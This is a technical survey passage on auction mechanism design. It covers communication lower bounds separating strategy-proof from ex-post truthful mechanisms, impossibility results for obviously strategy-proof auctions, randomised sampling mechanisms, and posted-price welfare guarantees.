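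According to Qiu's survey of the known limits for general valuations, the best possible ratio is of order m/log m for mechanisms that optimise over a fixed list, for those that use only value queries, and, under standard assumptions, for those that run in polynomial time. Qiu proved the same for strategy-proof mechanisms. A deterministic truthful auction that improved on m/log m would therefore have to fall outside all four groups, so it could be ex-post truthful but not strategy-proof.

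## Lower-bound proofs: the extra cost of dominant strategies

Qiu and colleagues describe lower bounds for deterministic ex-post truthful mechanisms as rare and restricted to special settings. Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be each bidder's best strategy however the others behave. This makes much stronger lower bounds possible, because bidders can threaten one another based on what they heard in an earlier round.

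### Threats that depend on what a bidder hears

In the earlier example, Alice bids aloud first in a second-price auction and gains by underbidding if Bob plans to answer an honest bid with a high one. To make such a threat, Bob must learn something about Alice's value before he acts and have two possible responses, one good for her and one bad. Researchers call a plan like his a contingent strategy.

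With two bidders, the seller can often prevent each from raising the other's prices in response to what they hear, without collecting complete valuations. Dobzinski proved that when the class of valuations is rich enough, for example all XOS valuations, the seller can turn any two-bidder ex-post truthful mechanism into a strategy-proof one that makes the same decisions, with only polynomially more communication. Mechanisms for these classes have so few possible menus that each bidder can name the menu the other will face in a short message. If both send their messages at once, neither can react to the other's. Gross substitutes bidders are an exception, because they can create too many different menus.

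The low-communication conversion also fails with more bidders. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) constructs an allocation rule for three bidders with general valuations that takes c bits of communication in an ex-post truthful mechanism but exponentially many in c in any strategy-proof one.

### The first exponential gap

Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, found the first gap of this size, with only two bidders. In a simplified version of their example, Alice cares about only one way of splitting m items into two equal halves, and she values one half at 4 and the other at 1. For every possible split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The best allocation uses Alice's split, giving Bob the half he values and Alice the other.

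If Alice names her favourite half and Bob then chooses, he can threaten to take whichever half she names, so she should name the other one. The seller can prevent this by asking Alice only for the split, not for her favourite half. Bob then cannot tell which half she prefers, and if she names a different split she gets nothing she values. This auction is strategy-proof and needs only about m bits of communication.

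The actual construction uses two independent copies of this auction, and the same fix no longer works. Bob can plan to give Alice the half worth 1 in each copy if she truthfully names both of her splits, but the half worth 4 in the first copy if she names any other split in the second. She then gets 2 in total by telling the truth and 4 by lying. Asking about the copies one after the other doesn't help, because Bob can make his choice in the second depend on what she said in the first.

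Rubinstein and colleagues proved that every strategy-proof mechanism for this problem needs exponentially many bits. With 20 items in each copy, an ex-post truthful auction takes 36 bits, of which 34 name Alice's two splits and 2 give Bob's choices. Their proof for mechanisms without payments implies that a strategy-proof one needs more than 4,000 bits. A modified construction extends the exponential bound to mechanisms with any payments, including payments to the bidders. The gap can't be more than exponential, because any conversation can be converted into a single round of simultaneous messages with at most an exponential increase in length. They designed these valuations to produce the gap, so the example doesn't settle what happens with ordinary classes of bidders.

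### Identical items and gross substitutes

Dobzinski and colleagues found the same problem in two settings that researchers had considered easy. One is the sale of m identical units to bidders who value each extra unit less than the one before. With two bidders, the seller can find the best division by binary search, which takes about 20 steps for a million units, and VCG prices make this ex-post truthful. But a strategy-proof mechanism that always finds the best division needs at least order m log m bits of communication, where m log m is about 20 million for a million units.

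A sale of two units shows why. Alice values one unit at either 6 or 8, and both units together at 10 in either case. Bob wants one unit, which he values at either 7 or 9. In all four combinations each bidder should get one unit. Bob's VCG price is the value Alice loses by not getting his unit, which is 4 if she values her first unit at 6 and 2 if she values it at 8.

Suppose Bob's first message reveals whether his value is 7 or 9, but Alice's first message is the same for both of her valuations. She can then plan to act as if her first unit were worth 6 if Bob reports 7, and 8 if he reports 9. If Bob's value is 7, he gains 3 by reporting it truthfully and 5 by reporting 9. To prevent this, the seller must make Alice commit to her value for one unit before she hears Bob's report. With m units, a similar argument applies to almost every division of the units, so her first message must contain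 almost her whole valuation.

The same kind of argument shows that a strategy-proof mechanism needs exponential communication to find the best allocation for two gross substitutes bidders. VCG needs much less communication for such bidders if only ex-post truthfulness is required.

For identical units, the problem can be solved by accepting a small loss of welfare. Dobzinski and colleagues gave a strategy-proof mechanism that achieves an approximation ratio of 1 + ε for any ε > 0 and uses a number of value queries polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε. They left open whether something similar is possible for gross substitutes.

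### General valuations and Qiu's theorems

For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve a ratio of m^(1−ε) for any constant ε > 0. A random draw among strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve a much better ratio, of order √m. They also showed that any deterministic strategy-proof mechanism for general valuations must be nearly simultaneous. Roughly, the seller fixes a bidder's package and payment right after that bidder's first message, unless the bidder sends a special message that postpones the decision. An ascending auction for a single lot has this form.

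In October 2026, Qiu extended the bounds to gross substitutes and XOS bidders and removed the ε from the bound for general valuations. The table gives the results for deterministic mechanisms that use at most 2^γ bits, where γ lies between log m and m. Polynomial communication corresponds to γ of order log m. Apart from the 1 and the 1.58, the entries are correct up to constant factors.

| Valuations | Honest bidders, polynomial communication | No strategy-proof mechanism can beat | A known strategy-proof mechanism achieves |
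|---|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/γ | m/γ |
| XOS | 1.58 | (m/γ)^(1/5) | √m |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | (m/γ)^(1/7) | √m |

A mechanism that works for one class of valuations also works for any subclass, so the lower bound for gross substitutes holds for submodular bidders, and the one for XOS holds for subadditive bidders. Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof, so the bounds apply to these mechanisms too.

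The bound for general valuations is tight because Qiu and Weinberg's chunk mechanism is strategy-proof and achieves m/γ. Its bidders can all report in a single round, before hearing from the others, their values for every package they might win. For the other classes a wide gap remains. Qiu's method can't fully close it for subadditive bidders because it derives limits on strategy-proof mechanisms from limits on simultaneous messages, which can already achieve a ratio of order m^(1/3).

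### How the proof works

The proof converts a good strategy-proof mechanism into a good protocol with one round of simultaneous messages, then shows that no such protocol exists. To build a problem that is hard for simultaneous messages, the proof uses hidden packages and divides the bidders into groups. Each group has its own reserved items, and all groups share one pool of items. Each group also has an exponentially long list of packages, divided among its members so that each package is liked by exactly one of them.

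One package on the group's list consists of exactly the reserved items. The others all use items from the pool, which puts them in conflict with the packages that other groups want. Almost all the achievable welfare therefore comes from giving each group's reserved package to the member who likes it. The seller knows which package is reserved but not who likes it, and the bidders can't tell which package is reserved because the reserved and shared items look the same to them. Unless the bidders describe their whole lists, the seller can do little better than pick a member at random, and the ratio is then of the same order as the number of bidders in a group.

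An auction with several rounds could solve this easily by having the seller announce the reserved packages and ask who wants them, but contingent strategies prevent a strategy-proof auction from doing so. Qiu adds a special item that is valuable to every bidder (for general valuations, it is the whole set of items). Consider the first round in which some bidder, say Carol, reveals anything. Suppose another bidder, Dan, sends the same message in that round whether the special item is worth little or a great deal to him. He can then plan to compete for it if Carol sends one message and leave it to her if she sends another. Carol would sometimes gain by sending the wrong message, so the auction would not be strategy-proof. Dan's message in that round must therefore change at some point as his value for the special item rises.

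The next step, amplification, shows that the first messages already contain enough information. Let the reserved package be worth 1 to Dan, the member who likes it. Before the auction, each bidder doubles their value for a tiny random sample of the packages on their list. Dan's first message is much shorter than his list, so it is usually consistent with both a value of 1 and a value of 2 for the reserved package.

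Suppose Dan has the lower value and wins the reserved package. He pays at most 1, because an honest bidder never pays more than the package is worth to him. If he had the higher value instead, he could copy this behaviour and gain at least 1, so bidding honestly must also gain him at least 1.

Suppose Dan's value for the special item rises in tiny steps until his first message changes from an old one to a new one. His valuations just before and just after the change are almost identical. If the other bidders could limit him to much less than 1 after the old message, they could threaten to do so, and to play normally after the new one. Dan would then lie and send the new message. So in a strategy-proof auction, the old message must guarantee him a value of about 1, whatever the others do next.

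The seller can now stop after one round. For each bidder, the seller finds the valuation that fits the first messages and has the highest guaranteed value, then works out how the auction would end with these valuations. Each reserved package goes to a member of its group, chosen with probability proportional to the value that bidder would receive in this outcome. Few bidders can receive much from the shared pool, so the reserved packages go to the right bidders often enough to give a good simultaneous protocol, but no such protocol exists.

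Dobzinski and colleagues did not need amplification because their bidders had all-or-nothing valuations, so any positive gain meant that the bidder got the full value. Bidders with gross substitutes or XOS valuations can make a small gain from a small part of a package, so the proof has to guarantee a large gain.

### Two bidders

These bounds need many bidders, since with two bidders the seller can guarantee half the maximum welfare by selling everything as one lot. Qiu therefore treated the two-bidder case separately, using matroid-rank valuations, a narrow type of gross substitutes. A bidder of this type values a package by the largest number of its items that they can use together. Any part of a usable set must also be usable, and if one usable set is smaller than another, adding some item from the larger set to the smaller one must give a usable set. For example, a bidder might be able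 to use at most two items of each colour. In the weighted version, items can have different values.

A strategy-proof mechanism for two bidders with weighted matroid-rank valuations needs exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the best welfare, even if it is a random draw among strategy-proof mechanisms. In the hard cases, one bidder's valuation encodes an exponentially long string of bits, and the other's picks out one position in it. The bit at that position determines who should get a tenth of the items. Each bidder also wants a special item whose price the other can influence, so each can threaten the other. Strategy-proofness then forces the first bidder to reveal almost any bit of the string in the first round, before learning which one matters. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro largely generated this proof after Qiu gave it the corresponding bound for simultaneous messages,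 and Qiu supplied ideas for extending it to many bidders.

Qiu also gives a mechanism that guarantees about 0.618 of the best welfare on average for two submodular bidders, a ratio of 1.618. No previous mechanism with polynomial communication had beaten one half for them, even among randomised ones that are only ex-post truthful. The new one first assigns each item at random:

- with probability 0.382, bidder 1 gets it for free;
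- with probability 0.382, bidder 2 gets it for free;
- with probability 0.236, it goes on sale.

Both bidders then report how much value each item on sale would add to what they already have. The bidder who reports the higher value for an item gets the right to buy it at the other's reported value, and each bidder buys their favourite package from the items they have a right to. This sale is the extended parallel second-price auction of Fikioris and Fotakis. Bidders can't affect their own prices, and both report before hearing anything. Exaggerating only gives a bidder the right to buy items for more than they add, and submodularity ensures that such items don't become more attractive in combination.

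Combining free items with sales offsets the weaknesses of each. When each item is valuable to only one bidder, giving everything away at random would secure half the welfare. The mechanism secures 61.8%, because the bidders who value the items get 38.2% of the value for free and buy a further 23.6%.

Suppose there are 100 items, bidder 1 values any one of them at 10 but wants only one, and bidder 2 values every item at 9. If all the items were on sale, bidder 1 would report 10 for each, get the right to buy them all, and buy only one. Welfare would be 10, while the optimum is 901. In Qiu's mechanism, bidder 1 almost certainly gets an item for free and then reports 0 for the rest. Bidder 2 gets about 62 items, and welfare is about 566, or 63% of the optimum.

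It is still unknown whether any deterministic ex-post truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can beat a one-half approximation for two submodular bidders. For two XOS bidders, the question is open even for randomised mechanisms.

### What the bounds assume

**Deterministic rules.** The many-bidder bounds do not apply to randomised strategy-proof mechanisms. Qiu cites one for XOS bidders with a ratio of order (log log m)², far better than any power of m. The lower-bound proof relies on the mechanism doing well on particular inputs, such as one where a single bidder values the special item far more than anyone else does. A randomised mechanism only has to do well on average over the rules it draws from, so each rule can fail on some inputs. Randomisation no longer helps when the guarantee is close to 100%, as in the two-bidder impossibility.

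Qiu assumes that the seller never pays bidders and that honest bidders never lose money. If the seller could pay bidders, it might be able to compensate a bidder whom others threaten with losing the special item. Most real auctions satisfy both conditions, so assuming them excludes little of practical interest. Rubinstein and colleagues find an exponential gap without either assumption.

The mechanism has to work for every combination of valuations in a class, and the hard classes contain extreme ones. With 10 items, the factors by which Qiu scales values run from about 10^−154 to 10^154. The constants in the proof are also so large that the bound on the ratio rises above 1 only when m/γ exceeds 160,000 for general valuations, about 3 × 10^14 for XOS and about 2 × 10^20 for gross substitutes. The theorems therefore describe how the loss grows with the number of items, but they don't give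 a limit for an auction of realistic size.

Qiu assumes that every bidder sees every message, as do Dobzinski and colleagues. Sending messages privately to the seller would make threats harder, but Dobzinski and colleagues knew of only one setting where private messages helped, a sale with several copies of each item. In the example of Rubinstein and colleagues, private messages can reduce communication by at most a factor of two.

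Contingent strategies often hurt the bidder who carries them out. If Bob values the item at 9 and lets Alice win with a bid of 8, he gives up a gain of 1. Rubinstein and colleagues call such strategies "crazy" because they don't maximise the bidder's own utility. Bob might still agree to one if Alice paid him a share of what she saved, but they could make a similar deal in a sealed-bid auction, where Bob can bid 0 in return for a payment. Because that auction is strategy-proof, Alice would still bid truthfully, but the seller would lose revenue. A seller who expects bidders to act only on their own values can rely on ex-post truthfulness and avoid the extra communication.

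## Game-tree proofs: what obviously strategy-proof auctions can achieve

A seller can prevent threats by collecting all the reports at once, but sealed auctions are generally not obviously strategy-proof (OSP). OSP requires the worst outcome of honest play to be at least as good as the best outcome of a lie. This requirement can rule out most of the achievable welfare, even if communication and computing time are unlimited.

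### Clock auctions when bidders can only win or lose

Li proved that when each participant can only win or lose, as in the sale of one item, the OSP mechanisms are exactly those equivalent to a personal clock auction. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) describes this format. Each bidder faces a personal price that moves in only one direction, and can quit whenever it changes. Prices may differ between bidders, and a bidder who quits may have to make or receive a payment. For example, if ten identical units are for sale and each bidder wants one, the seller can raise a common price until ten bidders remain. The units then go to the ten bidders who value them most.

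Clock auctions don't always find the best allocation, even in win-or-lose problems. Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, consider a buyer who needs the cheapest route through a network where each link belongs to a different firm. Suppose using a link costs its owner either 1 or 3, and the buyer must choose between a direct link and a route of two links. The buyer can ask each firm for its cost, choose the cheaper route and pay 3 to every firm on it. A direct link that costs 1 always wins, and a firm on the longer route never wins after reporting 3. Exaggerating therefore can't help anyone, and the mechanism is OSP.

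If both routes have two links, no OSP mechanism always finds the cheaper route. Suppose the buyer first asks a firm whose cost is 1. If the firm answers honestly, it may gain nothing, because the other link on its route may cost 3 while both links on the rival route cost 1. If it reports 3, it may still win and gain 2, because the other link on its route may cost 1 while both rival links cost 3. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that no other payments solve the problem. For firms with at most three possible costs, they also give a polynomial-time test of whether an optimal OSP mechanism exists. When one exists, the buyer may have to combine rising and falling prices.

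### Why a second item changes the problem

Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, proved that with two or more items, no OSP auction that charges losers nothing always maximizes welfare. This is true even if all bidders are additive, so that giving each item to whoever values it most would maximize welfare.

They illustrate the difficulty with a seller who auctions a bottle of wine and then a violin, each with a rising price. Suppose Alice values the wine at 4 and the violin at 10, and the price of the wine has reached 3. If only the wine were for sale, she should obviously stay in. With the violin still to come, she might stay in, be outbid for both items, and get nothing. If she drops out, she might get the violin for free, because nobody else wants it, and gain 10. The other violin bidders don't know what happened in the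 wine auction, so her decision can't affect the violin's price. But a bidder who compares only the worst outcome of staying in with the best outcome of dropping out ignores that fact.

The proof treats a mechanism as a tree in which one bidder chooses a message at each branching point and each path ends in an allocation and payments. Bade and Gonczarowski showed that a seller can carry out any OSP rule by having bidders send public messages one at a time, each narrowing down the speaker's possible valuations. The proof can therefore focus on the first point at which any bidder reveals anything.

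Bade and Gonczarowski allow each bidder three possible valuations. The first bidder with a choice has at least two messages available, so at least one message is honest for only one of the three valuations. A bidder who sends it honestly may gain little or nothing, because the rival may have the same valuation. The valuations are chosen so that the bidder could do much better by acting as if they had one of the other two, if the rival wanted something else.

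Ron proves that when bidders speak one at a time and hear everything, every strategy-proof mechanism is also OSP. In such a mechanism, rivals can react to each message as they like, so they can treat a bidder as badly as possible after an honest message and as well as possible after a lie. Strategy-proofness therefore requires the worst outcome of honesty to be at least as good as the best outcome of lying. An OSP auction must thus withstand the kind of threat Bob made to Alice, without simultaneous reports to prevent it.

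### Three types that nobody can tell apart

Bade and Gonczarowski showed only that some welfare must be lost. Ron proved in 2023 that no deterministic OSP mechanism for single-minded bidders has an approximation ratio better than min{m, n}, the smaller of the number of items and the number of bidders. The proof assumes that the seller never pays bidders and that honest bidders never lose money.

With two bidders and two items, a and b, the theorem says that no such mechanism can guarantee more than half the best welfare. Suppose Alice has one of three types:

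- the low type wants item a and values it at 1;
- the middle type wants item a and values it at 5;
- the pair type wants both items together and values them at 16.

Bob has the same three types, with item b in place of item a. If a mechanism always achieved more than half the best possible welfare, three things would follow.

If both bidders have the low type, the best welfare is 2, so both must win. Alice gets a and pays at most 1.

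If Alice has the middle type and Bob has the pair type, Bob must get both items, because 5 is less than half of 16. Alice gets nothing and pays nothing.

If Alice has the pair type and Bob has the low type, Alice must get both items, and she pays at most 4. If she valued the pair at only 4, she would still have to win, since welfare would otherwise be at most 1, and she would pay at most 4. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the price of a package doesn't depend on the winner's own report, so she pays the same when her value is 16.

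The outcome depends on the bidders' types, so one of them must reveal information about their type. Suppose Alice does so first (the argument for Bob is the same). At that point, Bob could still have any of his three types.

Suppose Alice has the middle type. If she is honest, she may get nothing, because Bob may want the pair. If she sends the low type's message, she may get a for at most 1 and gain at least 4, because Bob may have the low type. The mechanism is therefore OSP only if the middle and low types send the same message. If she sends the pair type's message, she may get both items for at most 4 and gain at least 1, since the pair contains a. So the middle and pair types must also send the same message. All three types then send the same message, so Alice reveals nothing, which is a contradiction.

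The proof depends on the middle type, because a bidder of that type would want to imitate both of the others. Without it, the other two types could send different messages. A bidder who values a at 1 gains nothing by pretending to want the pair if the pair costs 1 or more, and a bidder who wants the pair has no use for a alone.

For larger auctions, let k be the larger of m and n. Ron gives the three types values of 1, k² + 1 and k⁴, and adds bidders who each value one item at 1. The same proof works for identical units, with types that want either one unit or all of them.

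An ascending auction that sells all the items as a single lot achieves min{m, n}, for the same reason as the sealed single-lot auction described earlier. So for single-minded bidders, no deterministic OSP mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee than this crude auction.

### Additive and unit-demand bidders

Ron proved the same bound for additive and unit-demand bidders, which is more surprising because VCG finds the best allocation for both classes with little communication or computation. For additive bidders, VCG is a separate second-price auction for each item. With 100 items and 100 bidders, VCG always achieves the optimal welfare, while a deterministic OSP mechanism can't guarantee more than 1% of the optimum. The bound also applies to gross substitutes, submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, because all these classes contain the unit-demand valuations.

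The proof needs four types. In the smallest case, Alice's first three types value only a at 1, only a at 48, and only b at 48. Her fourth type values a at 10 and b at 8. The first three types are both additive and unit-demand because each values only one item, so almost the same argument covers both classes.

The fourth type takes the role of the middle type. The proof considers what this type gets if Bob values a at 48. Bob must get a, so Alice can get at most b. If she doesn't get b, she gains nothing, whereas she could gain at least 9 by imitating the type that values a at 1, if Bob turned out to want only b and to value it at 1. If she does get b, she pays at most 8, and the type that values only b would want to imitate her, because otherwise it may face a rival who also values b at 48 and then either lose or pay at least 20. In both cases, a chain of such incentives to imitate links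 all four types, so they must send the same message.

These are worst-case bounds, and the hard cases need values that are very far apart. In an auction with 100 items and 100 bidders, the four types have values ranging from 1 to 300 million. A seller who knows that values lie within a much narrower range may be able to do better.

### Where deterministic mechanisms do better

Ron gives an example with only two positive values. Suppose additive bidders value each item at 0, 3 or 8, and the seller charges 3 for every item. The bidders first take turns buying the items they value at 8, then take turns buying any remaining items they value at 3. Every item goes to a bidder who values it most. Bidders profit only on the items they value at 8, and each can buy all of those still available when their turn comes. Nothing that happens later can change this profit, so honesty is obviously best.

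Single-minded bidders are easier to handle if the seller knows which package each one wants and only their values are private. For this case, Ron cites an OSP mechanism by de Keijzer, Kyropoulou and Ventre that achieves a ratio of order √m, the same order as the greedy rule for single-minded bidders. The three-type proof fails here because a bidder known to want item a can't pretend to want the pair. Ron left open whether √m is the best possible.

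If the packages are private, another mechanism by the same three researchers achieves a ratio of k, where k is the size of the largest package that anyone wants. This is a good guarantee if everyone wants only a few items. It is consistent with Ron's bound because the hard cases for that bound include bidders who want all m items.

For identical units, too, the ratio depends on whether the seller knows how many units each bidder wants. When the seller knows, clock auctions achieve a ratio of order min{log m, log n}, and no OSP mechanism can achieve a ratio better than order √(log n). If the number is private, Ron's min{m, n} bound applies.

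A third case, in which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, is still partly open. The best deterministic OSP mechanism known has a ratio of order log n. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proved that with two bidders and two units, no such mechanism can beat a ratio of 2. With three units, the ratio falls to 1.5. The seller gives each bidder one unit for free and sells the third by ascending auction. This finds the best allocation unless one bidder should get all three units. In that case, that bidder wins two units, which are worth at least two-thirds as much to them as three.

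### Random sampling

All these bounds apply to deterministic mechanisms. Ron and Schoepflin showed that randomization makes a large difference. Their mechanisms are universally OSP, meaning each is a random draw among OSP mechanisms.

The mechanism for additive bidders starts with a coin toss for each bidder. Those who get heads form a sample, and they report their values to the seller but can't buy anything. The seller then prices each item at the highest value reported for it in the sample, and the other bidders take turns buying whatever they like at these prices.

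Suppose Alice values an item at 10, Bob at 8 and Carol at 3. With probability 1/4, Bob is in the sample and Alice is not, so the price is 8 and Alice buys the item. In general, an item goes to the bidder who values it most whenever that bidder is outside the sample and the bidder with the second-highest value is in it. Average welfare is therefore at least a quarter of the optimum.

Ron's proof takes the first bidder whose message can affect their own payoff and shows that this bidder may regret being honest. In the sampling mechanism, the first bidders to speak get nothing whatever they say, so they can't gain by lying. The seller fixes the prices before the remaining bidders speak, and everything on each bidder's menu is certain. Ron's theorem still applies to each possible draw of the sample. For example, if only Alice values anything and she lands in the sample, welfare is zero. But for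 any given set of valuations, bad draws are too unlikely to ruin average welfare.

The guarantee assumes that the bidders in the sample report their values honestly, although they gain nothing by doing so. A sampled bidder who wanted to harm a rival could report very high values and make the prices too high for everyone else.

For unit-demand bidders, using the highest sampled value as the price can fail badly. Suppose there are 10,000 items and 10,000 bidders, of whom 100 value any item at 2 and the rest value any item at 1. The sample almost certainly contains one of the 100 high-value bidders, so every item costs 2 and the low-value bidders buy nothing. Welfare is about 100, while the optimum is 10,100.

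Ron and Schoepflin instead adapt an algorithm that Rebecca Reiffenhäuser designed for bidders who arrive one after another. The seller puts the bidders in random order and uses the first 37% (a fraction of 1/e) only as a sample. When each later bidder arrives, the seller calculates the most welfare the earlier bidders could get from the remaining items. Each item's price is the amount of that welfare they would lose without it. The bidder buys their favourite item at these prices, if any is worth buying, and only then reports their values, which the seller uses to set prices for later bidders. The ratio is e, or about 2.72.

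For single-minded bidders who want a private number of identical units, the mechanism tosses a coin to choose between two methods. One is an ascending auction for the whole lot. The other samples half the bidders, finds the best welfare O that they could achieve on their own, and offers the units to the other half at a price of O/10m each. The ratio is 400, which comes from multiplying several rough estimates:

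- If one bidder values all the units at 1% of the optimum or more, the ascending auction secures at least that much. The coin picks it half the time, so average welfare is at least 1/200 of the optimum.
- Otherwise, there is at least an even chance that both halves could achieve a fifth of the optimum on their own. The price is then between 1/50m and 1/10m of the optimum.
- If at least half the units sell at this price, the buyers value them at 1% of the optimum or more. The coin picks the pricing method half the time and the sample is good at least half of that, which gives 1/400.
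- If fewer than half sell, nobody went without because the units ran out. Such a bidder would want more than half the units at this price, and would therefore value them at more than 1% of the optimum. Bidders who found the price too high account for at most a tenth of the optimum, so the buyers must secure at least another tenth.

The same mechanism also gives a ratio of 400 when each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

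Randomised OSP mechanisms can't match VCG, however. Ron and Schoepflin prove this for auctions of identical units where the number each bidder wants is private, using five combinations of valuations for two bidders. In the first, which has probability 1/3, both bidders want a single unit and value it equally, so a mechanism that serves only one of them loses half the welfare. In the other four, which have probability 1/6 each, one bidder values the whole lot far more than the other values one unit, so a wrong allocation loses almost all the welfare. Ron shows that every deterministic OSP mechanism makes a mistake in at least one of the five, and any mistake loses about 1/6 of the welfare on average. A random draw among such mechanisms can't do better, so the approximation ratio is at least 6/5.

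The table summarises the results for OSP mechanisms.

| Bidders | Best deterministic ratio | Ratio of a known randomised mechanism | No randomised mechanism can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | min{m, n} | 4 | 8/7 |
| Unit-demand | min{m, n} | 2.72 | 8/7 |
| Single-minded, identical units, private quantities | min{m, n} | 400 | 6/5 |
| Subadditive | min{m, n} | order (log log m)³ | 8/7 |
| General | min{m, n} | order √m | 8/7 |

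The mechanisms in the last two rows were not designed to be OSP, but Ron and Schoepflin noticed that they are. These mechanisms were the best randomised truthful ones with polynomial communication that the two researchers knew of in early 2025, so requiring OSP did not worsen the best known guarantee for these classes. Better truthful mechanisms that aren't OSP may still exist.

A limit of 8/7 means that at least an eighth of the welfare must be lost in some cases, but the known mechanisms allow much larger losses. The gap is smaller with two bidders and two items, because Ron and Schoepflin found mechanisms with a ratio of 4/3 for the first three rows. They left open whether any randomised OSP mechanism achieves a constant ratio for submodular or subadditive bidders. Proving that none does would need hard cases built from a growing number of combinations, whereas their proofs use only a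 fixed number.

### A ladder of simplicity

An OSP mechanism can still require a lot of planning. Pycia and Troyan give the example of chess. If White can always force a win, any winning strategy is obviously dominant, but finding one means looking many moves ahead. They therefore grade mechanisms by how many of their own future moves participants have to plan.

| Standard | Future moves to plan | Example |
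|---|---|---|
| Obviously strategy-proof | All of them | A winning strategy in chess |
| One-step simple | The next one | An ascending auction |
| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | None | Posted prices |

Each standard is stricter than the one above it. Suppose Alice values an item at 10 and the price in an ascending auction is 7. She can stay in now and plan to drop out at her next opportunity. This plan can't lose her money, so it is at least as good as dropping out now. At her next turn she can make a new plan and stay in again, so she never has to look more than one move ahead.

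If Alice can't rely on even her next move, staying in is no longer clearly best. She might stay in until the price reaches 15 and lose 5, while dropping out now costs her nothing. An ascending auction is therefore one-step simple but not strongly OSP.

In win-or-lose problems with payments, Pycia and Troyan prove that a seller loses nothing by insisting on one-step simplicity, because every personal clock auction has this property. Without payments, one-step simplicity excludes some OSP mechanisms. In one of their examples, two people divide 100 objects by taking turns to claim an object on offer or pass. It may be obviously dominant for someone to pass on their second choice at the first move, even though they might not be offered that object or their favourite until dozens of moves later. Seeing that passing is dominant takes a long chain of reasoning.

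If the range of possible preferences is rich enough, participants in a strongly OSP mechanism take turns, and each chooses once from a menu. With at least three options, participants get exactly what they choose. With only two, the outcome may still depend on what others do, but choosing the preferred option is always best. When the menu includes prices, the mechanism is a sequence of posted-price offers, which Pycia and Troyan see as one explanation of why posted prices are so common. Such a mechanism also works for people who doubt that they will stick to their plans, because each person chooses only once and doesn't need to plan later choices.

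The sampling mechanism for additive bidders also meets this strictest standard once the seller has tossed the coins, because every bidder makes a single move and those outside the sample get exactly what they choose. At least for these bidders, meeting the standard therefore need not mean a worse ratio than OSP mechanisms already achieve.

*An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) takes a more pessimistic view of limited planning. It assumes that participants plan k moves ahead, stick to the plan, and allow for the possibility that they will make the worst possible choices after that. In a rising auction with prices from 1 to 5, a bidder with a value of 4 might plan to stay in at 2 and 3, but worry that they might also stay in at 5 and lose 1, so dropping out immediately could be better. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that in win-or-lose problems,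 a mechanism that suits such people can ask each of them at most k + 2 questions, and the last question can have only a limited effect on what they get.

This restriction can greatly reduce the welfare a mechanism can guarantee. Ferraioli and Ventre studied a broad class of problems in which greedy algorithms are known to give good ratios. If each participant has 100 possible values, it is enough for them to plan 48 moves ahead to preserve the ratio. If they plan only 47 moves ahead, in some cases no mechanism of this kind can guarantee any fixed share of the best welfare. The drop is abrupt because the possible values in these cases are so far apart that the seller has to distinguish nearly all of them.

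### Menus for allocating tasks without money

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) studies OSP rules in a setting with many kinds of item and no payments. For example, a hospital might want to reassign cases among its doctors. It knows how well each doctor handles each type of case but not which cases the doctors would rather avoid. Every doctor has the right to keep their current mix of cases.

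The paper considers trading mechanisms, in which each doctor chooses from a menu of possible exchanges. The hospital then decides how much of each chosen exchange to carry out, possibly none, so doctors might keep their current caseload whatever they choose. A choice is obviously dominant only if no other option on the menu could leave the doctor better off than the current caseload.

Suppose there are two types of case, A and B, and a doctor finds an A case three units of work and a B case two. The doctor can save one unit of work either by taking on an extra A case and giving up two B cases, or by giving up an A case and taking on a B case. Whichever exchange the doctor chooses, the hospital might not carry it out, and the doctor might have done better with the other, so the menu is not OSP.

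Now suppose the doctor can shed only one B case by taking an extra A case, and must take two extra B cases to shed an A case. The first exchange attracts only doctors who find an A case less work than a B case, and the second only those who find an A case more than twice as much work as a B case. No doctor wants both exchanges, so the choice is obvious.

Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, apart from menus that let doctors only reduce their workload, this is essentially the only way to make a trading mechanism OSP. Each option moves the doctor's caseload in a fixed direction, and no two options may both be improvements for the same doctor, so two options can't take away the same type of case. A menu can therefore have at most one more option than there are types of case. With ten types, a doctor would see at most 11 options, including changing nothing.

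Allowing doctors to choose is nearly always useful. If every doctor currently handles some cases of each type and their preferences could fall in the same range, the hospital can improve on the current assignment whenever doctors differ in performance and their preferences are uncertain. Offering two doctors a single exchange, which goes ahead only if both accept, is enough to achieve some improvement. Any mechanism that is truthful on average can use choice to improve on the current assignment only in the same circumstances.

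This guarantee is weaker than an approximation ratio because it compares the result with the current assignment, not the best possible one. The characterisation covers only trading mechanisms, so other OSP rules might do better. Finding the best menus is a difficult computational problem that the paper doesn't solve, but the hospital takes little risk with imperfect menus, since it can always leave the current assignment unchanged.

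## Constructive proofs: how much welfare posted prices secure

Posted prices are simple for buyers, but any fixed list of prices fails for some valuations, because either nothing sells or the wrong buyer takes everything. A seller who knows how likely each valuation is can do much better on average. In the standard model, buyers arrive one at a time, and the seller cannot take back what a buyer has bought. Each buyer's valuation is drawn independently from a distribution the seller knows. The approximation ratio compares average welfare with the average optimal welfare.

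### One item

Suppose two buyers arrive one after the other for a single item. The first values it at 1. The second values it at 1/ε with probability ε, and otherwise at nothing. If ε is 1%, the second buyer has a 1% chance of valuing the item at 100. Selling to the first buyer gives a welfare of 1, and waiting for the second also gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 on average. Someone who knew the second buyer's value in advance would average 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. This average approaches 2 as ε shrinks, so no rule that decides as buyers arrive can guarantee more than half the average welfare achievable with foresight.

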